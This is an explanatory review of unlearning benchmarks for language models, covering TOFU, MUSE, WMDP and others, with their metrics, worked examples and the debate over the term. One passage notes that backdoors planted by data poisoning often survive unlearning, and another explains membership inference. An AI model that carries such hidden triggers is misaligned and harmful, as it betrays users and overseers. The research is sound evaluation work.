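# Comparing unlearning benchmarks for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

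## What an unlearning benchmark contains and what it can claim

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds, or at least no longer shows, some chosen part of what it learned. For large language models, the motives include law and safety. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists this right among the legal motives for unlearning, along with copyright suits such as the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. The safety motive is that a model trained on much of the web and the scientific literature may hold knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

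The obvious remedy, retraining the model from scratch without the offending texts, is too expensive for a modern language model, and outsiders who want to check the result rarely have the training data. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods that adjust the trained model, and benchmarks to test whether those methods work.

Three unlearning benchmarks dominate. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) imitates a request to delete personal data, and MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-way Evaluation) imitates a request to delete copyrighted books and news. Both are compliance benchmarks, built around the kind of deletion a law or a rights holder might demand. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a hazard benchmark that measures knowledge that would be useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A good score on WMDP therefore supports quite different claims about a model than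 a good score on TOFU does.

### The parts of a benchmark

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, divide an unlearning benchmark into four parts. The first is a target model, which has to forget something, sometimes with extra data that the benchmark's makers use to teach it what it will have to forget. The second is the texts used for unlearning: a forget set, which the model should no longer know or reproduce, and a retain set, on which it should perform as before. The third is test questions about both sets, and the fourth is the metrics that turn the model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, into scores. Papers use "forget set" for both the texts and the questions about them, so it is worth checking which one a result refers to.

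TOFU, for example, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, 4,000 in all. Its developers fine-tuned an existing model on all the pairs, training it a little further until it could answer the questions. The tester picks 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors for the model to forget. At 10%, the forget set holds 20 authors and 400 pairs, and the other 180 authors form the retain set. After applying the unlearning method, the tester asks the resulting model questions about both groups and uses the metrics to compare its answers.

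WMDP's 3,668 multiple-choice questions are used only for testing, and the unlearning method is applied to separate texts. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, uses the biomedical papers behind the biology questions and GitHub passages on the cybersecurity topics as its forget texts. Its retain texts are papers on general biology and passages on general computer science. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs the same benchmark with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Both papers report accuracy on the same questions, but the scores alone don't show that the two methods had to preserve different material.

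How close the retain set is to the forget set matters a good deal, because a method can preserve general knowledge while badly damaging knowledge related to what it removes. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) separates a "neighbor set" of related material from a "world set" of general knowledge. If the forget set covers weapon-related virology, general virology belongs in the neighbor set and the capital of Peru in the world set.

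Some benchmarks supply no forget texts, so the test questions alone define what the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues warn that developers then fit their methods to the test, and found in experiments that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks exposed supposedly forgotten answers.

### Injected knowledge and knowledge from pretraining

Unlearning benchmarks differ in where the target model acquired the knowledge to be removed. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit that brings together TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, sorts the common benchmarks into two groups by this source. TOFU, MUSE and LUME, a benchmark that mixes private and copyrighted material, first add the knowledge by fine-tuning and then require its removal. WMDP and RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning, on famous people) target what an off-the-shelf model learned in its general training,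 chiefly pretraining, the long first stage on a huge body of text.

Because injection adds the knowledge through fine-tuning, the tester knows that the model held it. Injection also makes it practical to produce a retrained model, meaning one trained in the same way but without the forget set. For TOFU, this is the same base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes a short run on at most a few thousand question-answer pairs. Because all the authors in TOFU are fictional, they cannot have appeared in the base model's training data, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

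Testing unlearning on freshly added facts is less realistic. A method that removes a few hundred of them may not be able to remove facts that a model absorbed from thousands of scattered documents. The difference is large enough that another benchmark, DUAL, was built to separate the two origins, as the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Testing the removal of pretraining knowledge has its own problems. Zephyr-7B, the open model that researchers often use with WMDP, was not fine-tuned on the benchmark's forget texts, and nobody can list all the documents from which it learned virology. Qiu and colleagues add that it is hard to verify whether a model ever held a given fact, and that WMDP requires erasure either way. With real material, it is also unclear how much a model should forget. For example, if it must forget the Harry Potter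 books, should it also forget what fan wikis and blogs say about them?

### Five benchmarks compared

The table below compares RWKU and LUME with the three dominant benchmarks, using figures mostly from Qiu and colleagues and from Thaker and colleagues. In TOFU, forget quality is the result of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. In MUSE, VerbMem measures how well the model continues a forgotten text word for word, and KnowMem measures how well it answers questions about that text. PrivLeak, also in MUSE, compares the unlearned and retrained models on how easily an attacker could tell from their behavior whether the forgotten texts were in their training data (membership inference). MMLU is a general exam-style test that serves as a proxy for everything the model should keep.

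| Benchmark | Purpose | Data | Target model | Main scores | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Deletion of personal data, simulated | 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5, fine-tuned on all the authors | Forget quality; model utility | Yes |
| MUSE | Removal of copyrighted text | Harry Potter books; BBC news articles | Llama-2-7B for the news setting, fine-tuned | VerbMem, KnowMem, PrivLeak; utility | Yes |
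| WMDP | Reduction of hazardous knowledge | 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with separate forget texts | Off the shelf, often Zephyr-7B | Accuracy on WMDP; accuracy on MMLU | No |
| RWKU | Removal of knowledge about real people | 200 celebrities, 13,131 questions | Off the shelf | Fill-in and question answering, membership inference, adversarial prompts; five utility tests | No |
| LUME | Removal of private and copyrighted content | 1,387 documents, both real and invented, with 4,394 test items | Fine-tuned on the documents | Text continuation; short answers | Feasible, since the knowledge is injected |

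Much of what researchers believe about unlearning methods rests on very few benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 in the public list Awesome LLM Unlearning. They found that 82% used forget questions and retain questions, and that TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. Papers that used one of the five most popular forget sets received over 80% of all the citations. MUSE, new that year, was not among the five. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that the list reflects its curators' choices, so these shares are rough.

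The closest thing to a later count is a table in the survey by Qiu and colleagues, who reviewed more than 180 papers and recorded which of them used each of 18 benchmarks. Its entries add up to 31 papers for TOFU, 17 for WMDP, 10 for MUSE and 3 for RWKU. These counts can't be read as shares, because an unknown number of the 180 papers ran no benchmark. Seven papers appear under both TOFU and WMDP, and only two of those also appear under MUSE, so up to late 2025 very few papers had tested one method for privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, still names TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as dominant but gives no count.

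### The methods under test

Six methods recur in the results. The descriptions here follow Ren and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and, for SimNPO, Qiu and colleagues.

- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse: it adjusts the model's weights so as to lower the probability of the forget-set text, where ordinary training would raise it.
- Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, so that the quantity to minimize becomes L_forget + λ·L_retain, with λ setting how much preservation counts.
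- NPO (negative preference optimization) also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but each example counts for less as its probability falls relative to the original model, which slows the collapse into useless output that gradient ascent tends to cause.
- SimNPO is a variant of NPO that corrects for the length of the answer.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on forget texts toward a fixed random vector and holds its activations on retain texts to their original values.
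- Refusal training fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know", or something like it, to questions about the forget set.

Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by intention. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge from the weights, while RMU and refusal training are meant to keep it out of the output, even though it may still be in the weights. They also report growing doubt about whether the removal methods remove any knowledge or only suppress it more thoroughly. A method's purpose is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and the reader has to look at the test.

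### Three claims

A claim of successful unlearning may mean that the influence of certain data is gone, that the model no longer reproduces certain text, or that the model has become less capable at something. Papers often don't specify which they mean.

Deletion of influence has the most exact definition. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, set it out as follows. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R what remains of D without F. Unlearning is exact if the models it yields follow the same probability distribution as models trained on R alone. (It has to be a distribution, since training involves chance and two runs end in different weights.) It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays within a tolerance τ. One common version, which researchers borrowed from the theory of differential privacy,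 requires for every set S of possible outcomes that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. With ε and δ near zero, an observer can hardly tell which model is which. No benchmark for language models tests anything so strong. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts falls short of exact unlearning, and a finite list of prompts is what TOFU has. Still, TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak at least point the right way, because both take the retrained model as their standard.

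VerbMem and KnowMem test a model's output: VerbMem measures whether it still reproduces a text, and KnowMem whether it still retells what the text says. Lower scores count as better, and no retrained model is needed for comparison. These measurements may be all a publisher wants after finding long passages of a novel in a chatbot's replies.

WMDP measures reduced capability, but only in a limited way. Xu and colleagues point out that it tests answers to questions about hazardous subjects, not harmful action. It does not require the model to forget any particular document. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), another methods paper, describes the target as a whole domain of knowledge, whereas other benchmarks target specific documents or identities.

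In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a model learned a fact from a deleted document and also from ten others that nobody asked to delete. A model retrained without the deleted document would still state the fact, so a correctly unlearned model should too. A model trained to refuse reproduces nothing, but the data's influence on it may be fully intact. A very low score can therefore be a bad sign. A retrained model asked about the forget set will guess, and some of its guesses will share words with the right answer, so it scores above zero on word overlap. A model that refuses every question scores near zero, which shows that it behaves differently from a model that never saw the data.

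A model can also keep capabilities it gained from the data it was meant to forget. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must later unlearn them. If the model refuses to answer the problems in that collection but keeps the general mathematical skill it gained from them, it will pass a test limited to those problems. The deletion standard requires removing the skill too, to the extent that a model retrained without the traces would lack it. Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments on data poisoning, in which someone plants training samples to induce a hidden misbehavior. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) used such samples as the forget set and found that existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior.

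### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of training data, and to call everything else by another name, such as suppression, editing or alignment. Their first reason is that deletion has a well-defined goal. A forget set is a definite list of data, and retraining without it gives a definite standard. "Forget how to make bombs" comes with no such list or standard, because someone must decide whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or a good part of chemistry as well. This is a policy decision, and two reasonable developers could make it differently.

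The other reason is that a shared name lets people use metrics for claims the metrics can't support. As evidence, the paper cites two later studies, by Yuan and colleagues and by Wuerkaixi and colleagues (both 2025), that ran TOFU without the retrained model it provides for comparison. They judged forgetting by whether the model still produced the right answer, so they used a benchmark designed to test deletion as a test of output, under the same name. In the paper's reading, WMDP measures suppression of a capability, RWKU measures the robustness of suppressed knowledge, and neither measures unlearning.

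Most of the field uses "unlearning" more loosely, and carelessness is only part of the reason. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), an early review, already listed TOFU, MUSE and WMDP together as unlearning datasets. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, define unlearning as the selective removal of information while general usefulness stays intact, which covers all three. Xu and colleagues make the best argument for this usage, which is that a request to remove something from a language model need not name any training data, because a fact or a capability may come from records that nobody can identify. Under the strict definition, fulfilling such a request could never count as unlearning, however thoroughly a method removed the fact or capability from the weights. Dorna and colleagues combine the two ideas and describe the aim as removing the influence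 of a forget set to remove the capabilities that go with it.

Yoon and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to check a deletion. They answer that a goal doesn't change because it is hard to reach, and that a paper can use a stand-in, such as the last checkpoint before the forget set entered training, if it says so. Another is that it is enough for the model to stay silent on the topic. They agree that it often is, but point out that paraphrased questions or a little further training can bring the answers back. A third is that a retrained model may be the wrong target, since it may invent answers or still give the right one from other sources. They reply that wanting a model to behave differently from a retrained one is a different goal, and that people should use a different word for it.

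On hazardous knowledge, the broader camp seems to have the stronger argument in substance, if not in terminology. If a retrained model could still explain how to enhance a virus because of papers outside the forget set, a safety evaluator would not be reassured by an unlearned model that matched it perfectly. For that evaluator, retraining is the wrong standard, and it also takes a lot of compute. Yoon and colleagues do not deny that such goals are legitimate, so their argument does not weaken WMDP as a measure of capability.

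The remaining disagreement is about labels, and the sides are close. The paper calls it a reasonable compromise to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that the qualifier also determines what evidence is required. It objects to work that opens with the right to erasure and then reports, as proof of success, that word overlap with the forgotten answers has dropped toward zero.

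## Comparing the model with one never trained on the data

TOFU's forget quality and MUSE's PrivLeak both compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. An unlearned model scores best when it matches the retrained one, so a method can fail by forgetting too much as well as too little.

### The truth ratio

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built forget quality out of a simpler quantity, the truth ratio, which the tester computes for one question at a time. One of their questions asks in which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes. The answer in the training data is historical fiction. GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of that answer, along with wrong answers in the same form, such as one naming romance. Each question has five wrong answers. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the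 paraphrased right one:

R = [average over the wrong answers of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)] / P(paraphrased answer | question)^(1/length)

Length here is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes one by one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to be less likely than short ones regardless of what they say. The exponent corrects for this by taking a root of the product, which gives a typical probability per token.

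Suppose the paraphrased answer has 8 tokens and the model gives it a probability of 0.0039. The eighth root of 0.0039 is 0.5, which is the typical probability per token. A 16-token answer with the same typical probability would have a total of only 0.000015, so the raw numbers can't be compared. Suppose the five wrong answers, after the same correction, come to 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Their average is 0.20, so R = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, and the model gives the right answer a clearly higher probability than the wrong ones. If unlearning then lowers the right answer to 0.25 and leaves the wrong ones unchanged, R rises to 0.8. A model never trained on data about Montenegro should give romance and historical fiction about the same probability, which puts R around 1. It won't be exactly 1 for every question, because some answers are easier to guess than others.

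The formula uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. The paraphrase also helps detect a model that no longer reproduces the trained answer but still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

### From truth ratios to forget quality

A single truth ratio is weak evidence, so the tester computes one for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the retrained one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two lists. For any value t, each model has some share of its ratios at or below t. The test's statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares across all values of t.

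The last step turns D into a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. For a forget set of n questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

forget quality ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²).

TOFU's 5% split has 200 forget questions. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.7, against 50% of the retrained model's, and the gap is nowhere larger, D = 0.10 and forget quality is about 0.27. A model with D = 0.15 would score about 0.02. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, the first model passes and the second fails. Some papers report the p-value and others its base-10 logarithm, which is −0.57 for the first model, −1.65 for the second and 0 for a perfect score.

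Maini and colleagues chose this test over a t-test because a t-test compares only averages. They also considered comparing raw probabilities, but these can vary between retrained models that differ only in their random seed. To check their choice, they compared models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data with one another, on forget questions that none of them had seen. The p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. Comparing the 90% model with a model trained on all the data gave a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁹.

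Another, less reassuring check in the paper compares the retrained models with the base model, Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning on TOFU, which has never seen any of the dataset's authors. The base model scored 0.003 on the 10% split and 0.03 on the 5% split. Both scores fail the usual threshold, although the paper counts the base model as indistinguishable from the retrained ones. It probably fails because the retrained models learned how TOFU answers sound from the data on the other authors. To pass, a model therefore has to match one given the same training minus the forget set, and knowing nothing about the subject is not enough.

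A high p-value also means only that the test found no difference between the models, not that there is none, and a given difference is harder to detect when the forget set is small. The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question, so two models could have the same spread of ratios and still know quite different facts.

Lizzo and Heck misdefine forget quality as a comparison with the original model. Under their definition, a model that had forgotten nothing would get a perfect score.

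A further weakness is that the result depends heavily on the reference answer, as Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B to remove 1% of TOFU, and the logarithm of forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet the model still answered, word for word, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score fell to −31.05. That figure is puzzling, since a test on 40 questions per model should not go below about −22.7, but the recited answers are enough to show that the model retained the information. The model also still clearly fails TOFU's test at −5.03, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. The score misleads readers who take the improvement for progress, and papers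 often present it that way.

Their alternative, FADE, doesn't use reference answers. The unlearned and retrained models each generate 100 answers to every question, and the tester measures how much less likely each model's answers are under the other model. The score is the sum of the two averages, and it is zero only if the models behave alike. Cho and colleagues tested five methods on TOFU, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, and found that unlearning often moved the model further from the retrained one, even while forget quality improved.

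### Membership inference and PrivLeak

PrivLeak uses membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Membership inference works because models tend to assign higher probabilities to texts they were trained on. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, explain the harm with a patient whose record was used to train a model that diagnoses a disease. Even if the model never repeats a word of the record, anyone who can tell that the record was in the training data can connect the patient with the disease.

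MUSE uses a membership test, Min-K% Prob, which considers only the least probable tokens of a text, since even these are rarely very improbable in a text the model was trained on. MUSE applies the test to the forgotten texts and to held-out texts, which were in neither the original nor the retrained model's training data.

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes how well the test separates the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten text has a higher score than a randomly chosen held-out text. An AUC of 0.5 means the test is no better than chance, while 0 or 1 means it separates the groups perfectly.

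The direction needs care. By the usual convention, a successful attack has an AUC near 1. In MUSE's results, the AUC is close to 0 for the model before unlearning, when the attack works best. In effect, then, MUSE's AUC is the share of pairs in which the forgotten text looks less familiar than the held-out one. Anyone who computes it the usual way round will get PrivLeak with the wrong sign. The formula is

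PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model,

which papers usually multiply by 100. A small invented example shows both ways of failing. The numbers in the table measure how surprising each text is to the model, and for simplicity the three held-out texts get the same values, 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, from every model. Three forgotten texts and three held-out ones make nine pairs.

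| Model | Surprise at the three forgotten texts | Pairs in which the forgotten text is more surprising | AUC | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.9, 2.2, 2.7 | 4 of 9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Forgot too little | 1.0, 1.4, 2.1 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | −75 |
| Forgot too much | 2.5, 4.0, 5.5 | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | +100 |

So a large negative value means under-forgetting, and a large positive value means over-forgetting. Lee and colleagues state the same convention, but one row of their results has "under-unlearn" beside a value of +109.6, which must be a mistake.

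The formula includes the retrained model because the forgotten and held-out texts may differ in ways unrelated to training. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47, not 0.5. With 0.47 as the standard, the PrivLeak scale is slightly lopsided, running from −100 to about +113. Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5 and +5. Such a narrow band requires a stable measurement, but according to *EvoMU* (2026), Min-K% Prob can vary a good deal with the sample of texts.

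### Why the lowest score is not the target

A model that has never seen the forget set can still give answers that overlap a good deal with the correct ones. Before fine-tuning on TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.98 and 0.87. The overlap before fine-tuning is partly because answers tend to repeat the author's name and other words from the question.

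*Forget What Comes Next* illustrates the same effect with a simplified version of the answer about the florist and the game developer. Only three of its nine tokens, "florist", "game" and "developer", contain the secret information. A model that has forgotten those three can still predict the other six, or 67% of the tokens.

MUSE's retrained models also score well above zero. The one for news scored 33.1 out of 100 on questions about articles it was never trained on, and 20.8 on continuing them. The one for the Harry Potter books scored 28.9 and 14.3. Lee and colleagues say that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained one on any metric, but on these two they count any score below the retrained model's as a success. Gradient ascent meets that criterion with 0 on both, although it also scored 0 on questions about the retain set, which means it had wrecked the model.

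The same mixture appears in work on TOFU. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports forget quality but also treats lower word overlap, lower probability and a higher truth ratio on the forget set as better, an interpretation that began with the TOFU paper. The two rules agree only until the unlearned model reaches the retrained model's level. If the truth ratios keep rising after that, forget quality gets worse, even though a higher truth ratio still counts as an improvement under the other rule.

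Pushing probabilities too low can also defeat the purpose of a privacy request. News articles that a model has never seen get unremarkable probabilities, so if one article's probability is far lower than those of similar articles, an outsider can infer that somebody trained the model to avoid it and that it was therefore once in the training data. Lee and colleagues measured a PrivLeak of 108.1 on the news articles for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47, which implies an AUC of about 0.98 for the unlearned model. Given one forgotten and one held-out article, an attacker who always guessed that the less probable one was the forgotten one would be right about 98% of the time.

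A PrivLeak near zero doesn't guarantee success either. On the news articles, plain gradient ascent scored 5.2, just outside the accepted band and by far the best of the eight methods tested, but the resulting model could no longer answer any question about the retain set. A plausible explanation is that the model assigned equally low probabilities to forgotten and held-out articles, so an attacker couldn't tell them apart. On the books, gradient ascent damaged the model just as badly but left a PrivLeak of −25, so the forgotten text was still recognizable even though the model could no longer produce any of it.

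Forget quality has a similar weakness. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may pass the test by assigning equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. In their own checks, a model with random weights scored around 10⁻¹⁹ and failed, perhaps because its ratios are more tightly clustered than a trained model's. But some badly damaged models passed, so Maini and colleagues insist on reading forget quality together with utility.

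### What methods have reached

The early results were poor. In January 2024, Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference, refusal training and a method that penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, Llama-2-7B never got above a forget quality of 0.01 and Phi-1.5 stayed below 0.001. Unlearning for twice as long did not raise Phi-1.5's score above the 0.05 threshold. With larger forget sets, some versions reached high forget quality, but by then they were useless, and one answered "running running running" to a question about an author's career plans.

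MUSE's privacy results, from July 2024, were no better. None of its eight methods scored between −5 and +5 on either the news or the books. On the news articles, the methods that kept the model's predictions on the retain set stable scored about −96, so they had barely reduced the leak. Those that used ordinary training on the retain set overshot, scoring more than +100.

Unlearning methods soon began to pass TOFU's test. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split. On the two larger splits, the method's answers also came closest to the retrained model's in word overlap, while competing methods scored much lower because their answers were mostly nonsense. The method uses a second model's output scores to correct those of the original model as it generates text. Yoon and colleagues class this as an external filter because the original model's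 weights don't change. A model can therefore reach a near-perfect forget quality while still containing everything it was supposed to forget.

Results for later methods are mixed. In their 2026 survey, Lizzo and Heck report that a method called UNLEARN passes the forget-quality test with little loss of the model's other abilities, and that another, FLAT, falls just short of the threshold. On MUSE, *GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak of −3.80 for news and −0.22 for books, both inside the accepted band, using an edit that needs no iterative training. In the same comparison, NPO and gradient difference still exceed 100 on news, much as they did in 2024.

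*GROM* has not matched the retrained model in every respect, though. Its score for continuing text from the books falls from 99.56 to 2.40, whereas Lee and colleagues' retrained model scored 14.3. This counts as a success under MUSE's rule that lower is better, but scoring so far below the retrained model suggests that the edit suppresses ordinary guesses along with memorized text.

### When there is no retrained model

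For injected knowledge, the retrained model is cheap. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, needed about ten minutes to train a new Llama-3.2-1B model on TOFU. They argue that evaluators should use this to repeat the whole experiment from several starting models, where common practice is to run the unlearning method several times on one. If there are I starting models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

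(1/I) · (variance due to training + variance due to unlearning / J).

With a single starting model, I = 1, and extra unlearning runs don't shrink the first term. In image-classification experiments with 75 starting models, most methods' results varied more with the starting model than with the randomness of unlearning, and tests on language models confirmed the problem there too. A forget quality computed from one unlearned and one retrained model should therefore be treated as one random sample.

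Outside such setups, developers can rarely afford to retrain a model, because they would have to repeat the pretraining. Even for classifiers, the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition specified more than 500 copies of the model, which nobody could supply for a large language model. For hazardous knowledge, the nearest equivalent to a retrained model is one pretrained on filtered data.

*Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) explains why distance from the original model is a poor substitute for comparison with a retrained one. Many unlearning methods also train the model further on the retain set, which shifts its probabilities on the forget set as well. Part of the distance from the original therefore has nothing to do with forgetting, and even a perfectly unlearned model would show it. The paper estimates this shift and corrects the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic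 for it. This gives an estimate of the distance to a retrained model without training one, but its accuracy depends on the correction.

Another option is to fix the target in advance. *TULIP* (2026) compares its models with a retrained one on TOFU, but on WMDP it aims for 25% accuracy, the rate of random guessing among four options. *Forget What Comes Next* also uses a retrained model for TOFU and a fixed target for WMDP. A fixed target suits WMDP because the aim there is to reduce a capability, not to match a retrained model.

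Fixed targets are harder to justify on TOFU, where the retrained model is available. *KUDA* (2026) describes the retrained model as the gold standard for forgetting, but scores its results with metrics from Yuan and colleagues that treat a truth ratio of 1 as ideal. A retrained model's ratios spread out around 1, as explained above, so a method that brought every ratio to exactly 1 would get a perfect score but fail the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The score indicates that the model no longer favors the right answer, but not that it behaves as if it had never seen the author.

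Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, also set forget quality aside. They instead report extraction strength, a score for how little of a text the model must see before it completes the rest exactly, and call it more reliable. They may be right, given how easily the choice of reference answer changes forget quality. But they treat smaller values on the forget set as better, however small they get. In one comparison on Phi-1.5, three variants of their method score between 0.006 and 0.045. They give no value for a retrained model, so readers can't tell whether any variant overshot, as the one at 0.006 would have if a retrained model scored 0.03.

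Scores like these can still rank methods by how well they prevent disclosure, if the methods ran under the same conditions. A claim about deletion also requires the retrained model's score on the same measure.

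## Testing for copied text and retold content

A rights holder usually wants to know what a model can still output after unlearning. MUSE tests this with two scores, VerbMem for recitation and KnowMem for answers to questions. Both are based on word overlap, so a model can do well on them and still retell a story in other words.

### VerbMem and KnowMem

For VerbMem, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and lets it write on. ROUGE-L then compares this continuation with the real one. It uses their longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Precision, P, is the length of that series divided by the length of the model's text, and recall, R, is its length divided by the length of the real text. The score combines the two:

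ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

The score for each passage is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. VerbMem is the average over all the passages, and papers often multiply it by 100.

KnowMem applies the same formula to short answers. Lee and colleagues cut the books and articles into excerpts of 2,048 tokens and had GPT-4 write questions that a reader could answer only from details in the excerpt. They kept only answers that were short phrases copied exactly from the text. The answer to one news question, about who will moderate an online event with the politician Ron DeSantis, is "tech entrepreneur David Sacks".

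Word overlap is a crude way to mark such answers. "David Sacks" is right but scores 0.67 because it contains only half the words of the reference answer. "Tech entrepreneur Elon Musk" is wrong but scores 0.5. Dorna and colleagues warn that the problem can be worse with TOFU's full-sentence answers.

The two scores can conflict. For example, suppose a novel the model was meant to unlearn contains the sentence "Old Marta hid the brass key under the third stair before the soldiers came." The tester gives the model the first six words to see whether it reproduces the remaining eight, then asks where Marta hid the key. The reference answer is "under the third stair".

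| | Retrained model | Unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | in the drawer before she went to bed | beneath step three just before enemy troops arrived |
| Shared words, in order | the, before | before |
| VerbMem | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| Answer to the question | in the drawer | under the third stair |
| KnowMem | 0.29 | 1 |

Under MUSE's rule, a model passes if it scores below the retrained one, so the unlearned model passes VerbMem and fails KnowMem. Its continuation had already revealed all of the content, but in words that ROUGE-L doesn't match. The model failed KnowMem only because it happened to answer in the novel's own words. If it had answered "beneath step three", it would have scored 0 and passed both tests.

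### Exact memorization and extraction strength

In VerbMem, one changed word near the start can send the rest of the continuation in another direction. Two other scores avoid this by putting the model back on the original text. Let x be the prompt and y the text that should follow, with |y| tokens. In the definitions that Dorna and colleagues use, exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model guesses correctly when it sees the true text up to that point:

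EM = (1/|y|) · Σₖ 1[the most probable token after x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is yₖ]

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Extraction strength depends on how much of the text the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly:

ES = 1 − k/|y|, where k is the smallest number of tokens of y that is enough.

In the earlier sentence about Marta, each word counts as one token. After "the brass key", the unlearned model predicts "beneath" instead of "under". Given "under", it correctly predicts "the" and then "third", but then predicts "step" instead of "stair". Given "stair", it predicts the last four words correctly. Six of its eight predictions are correct, so EM = 0.75. If the tester supplies fewer than four words of the continuation, the model doesn't reproduce the rest exactly. With all four words of "under the third stair", it does, so k = 4 and ES = 1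 − 4/8 = 0.5. A model that reproduced the whole continuation from the prompt alone would have k = 0 and score 1 on both metrics.

The model that looked almost clean on VerbMem, at 0.125, can therefore still recite half the continuation once someone supplies the other half.

If the model always picks its most probable token, extraction strength is the length of the unbroken run of correct guesses at the end of the text, divided by the total length. It cannot exceed exact memorization and can be much lower. A model that misses only the last word of Marta's sentence scores 0.875 on exact memorization and 0 on extraction strength. However, exact memorization also counts words that anyone could guess from the grammar. The 67% in the earlier example of the florist and the game developer was a score of this kind, for a model that had forgotten everything that mattered. Of the 12 metrics that Dorna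 and colleagues compared, extraction strength was the most reliable overall.

### Results on news and books

The table gives the 2024 results from Lee and colleagues, multiplied by 100. "Retained" is the KnowMem score on questions about the retain set, which for the books is pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki. Two methods are new here, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, and both first train the model further on the forget set. Task vectors then subtract the resulting change in the weights from the original model. As the original model generates text, Who's Harry Potter lowers the probability of the words that the further-trained model favors.

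| Model | News: VerbMem | News: KnowMem | News: retained | Books: VerbMem | Books: KnowMem | Books: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
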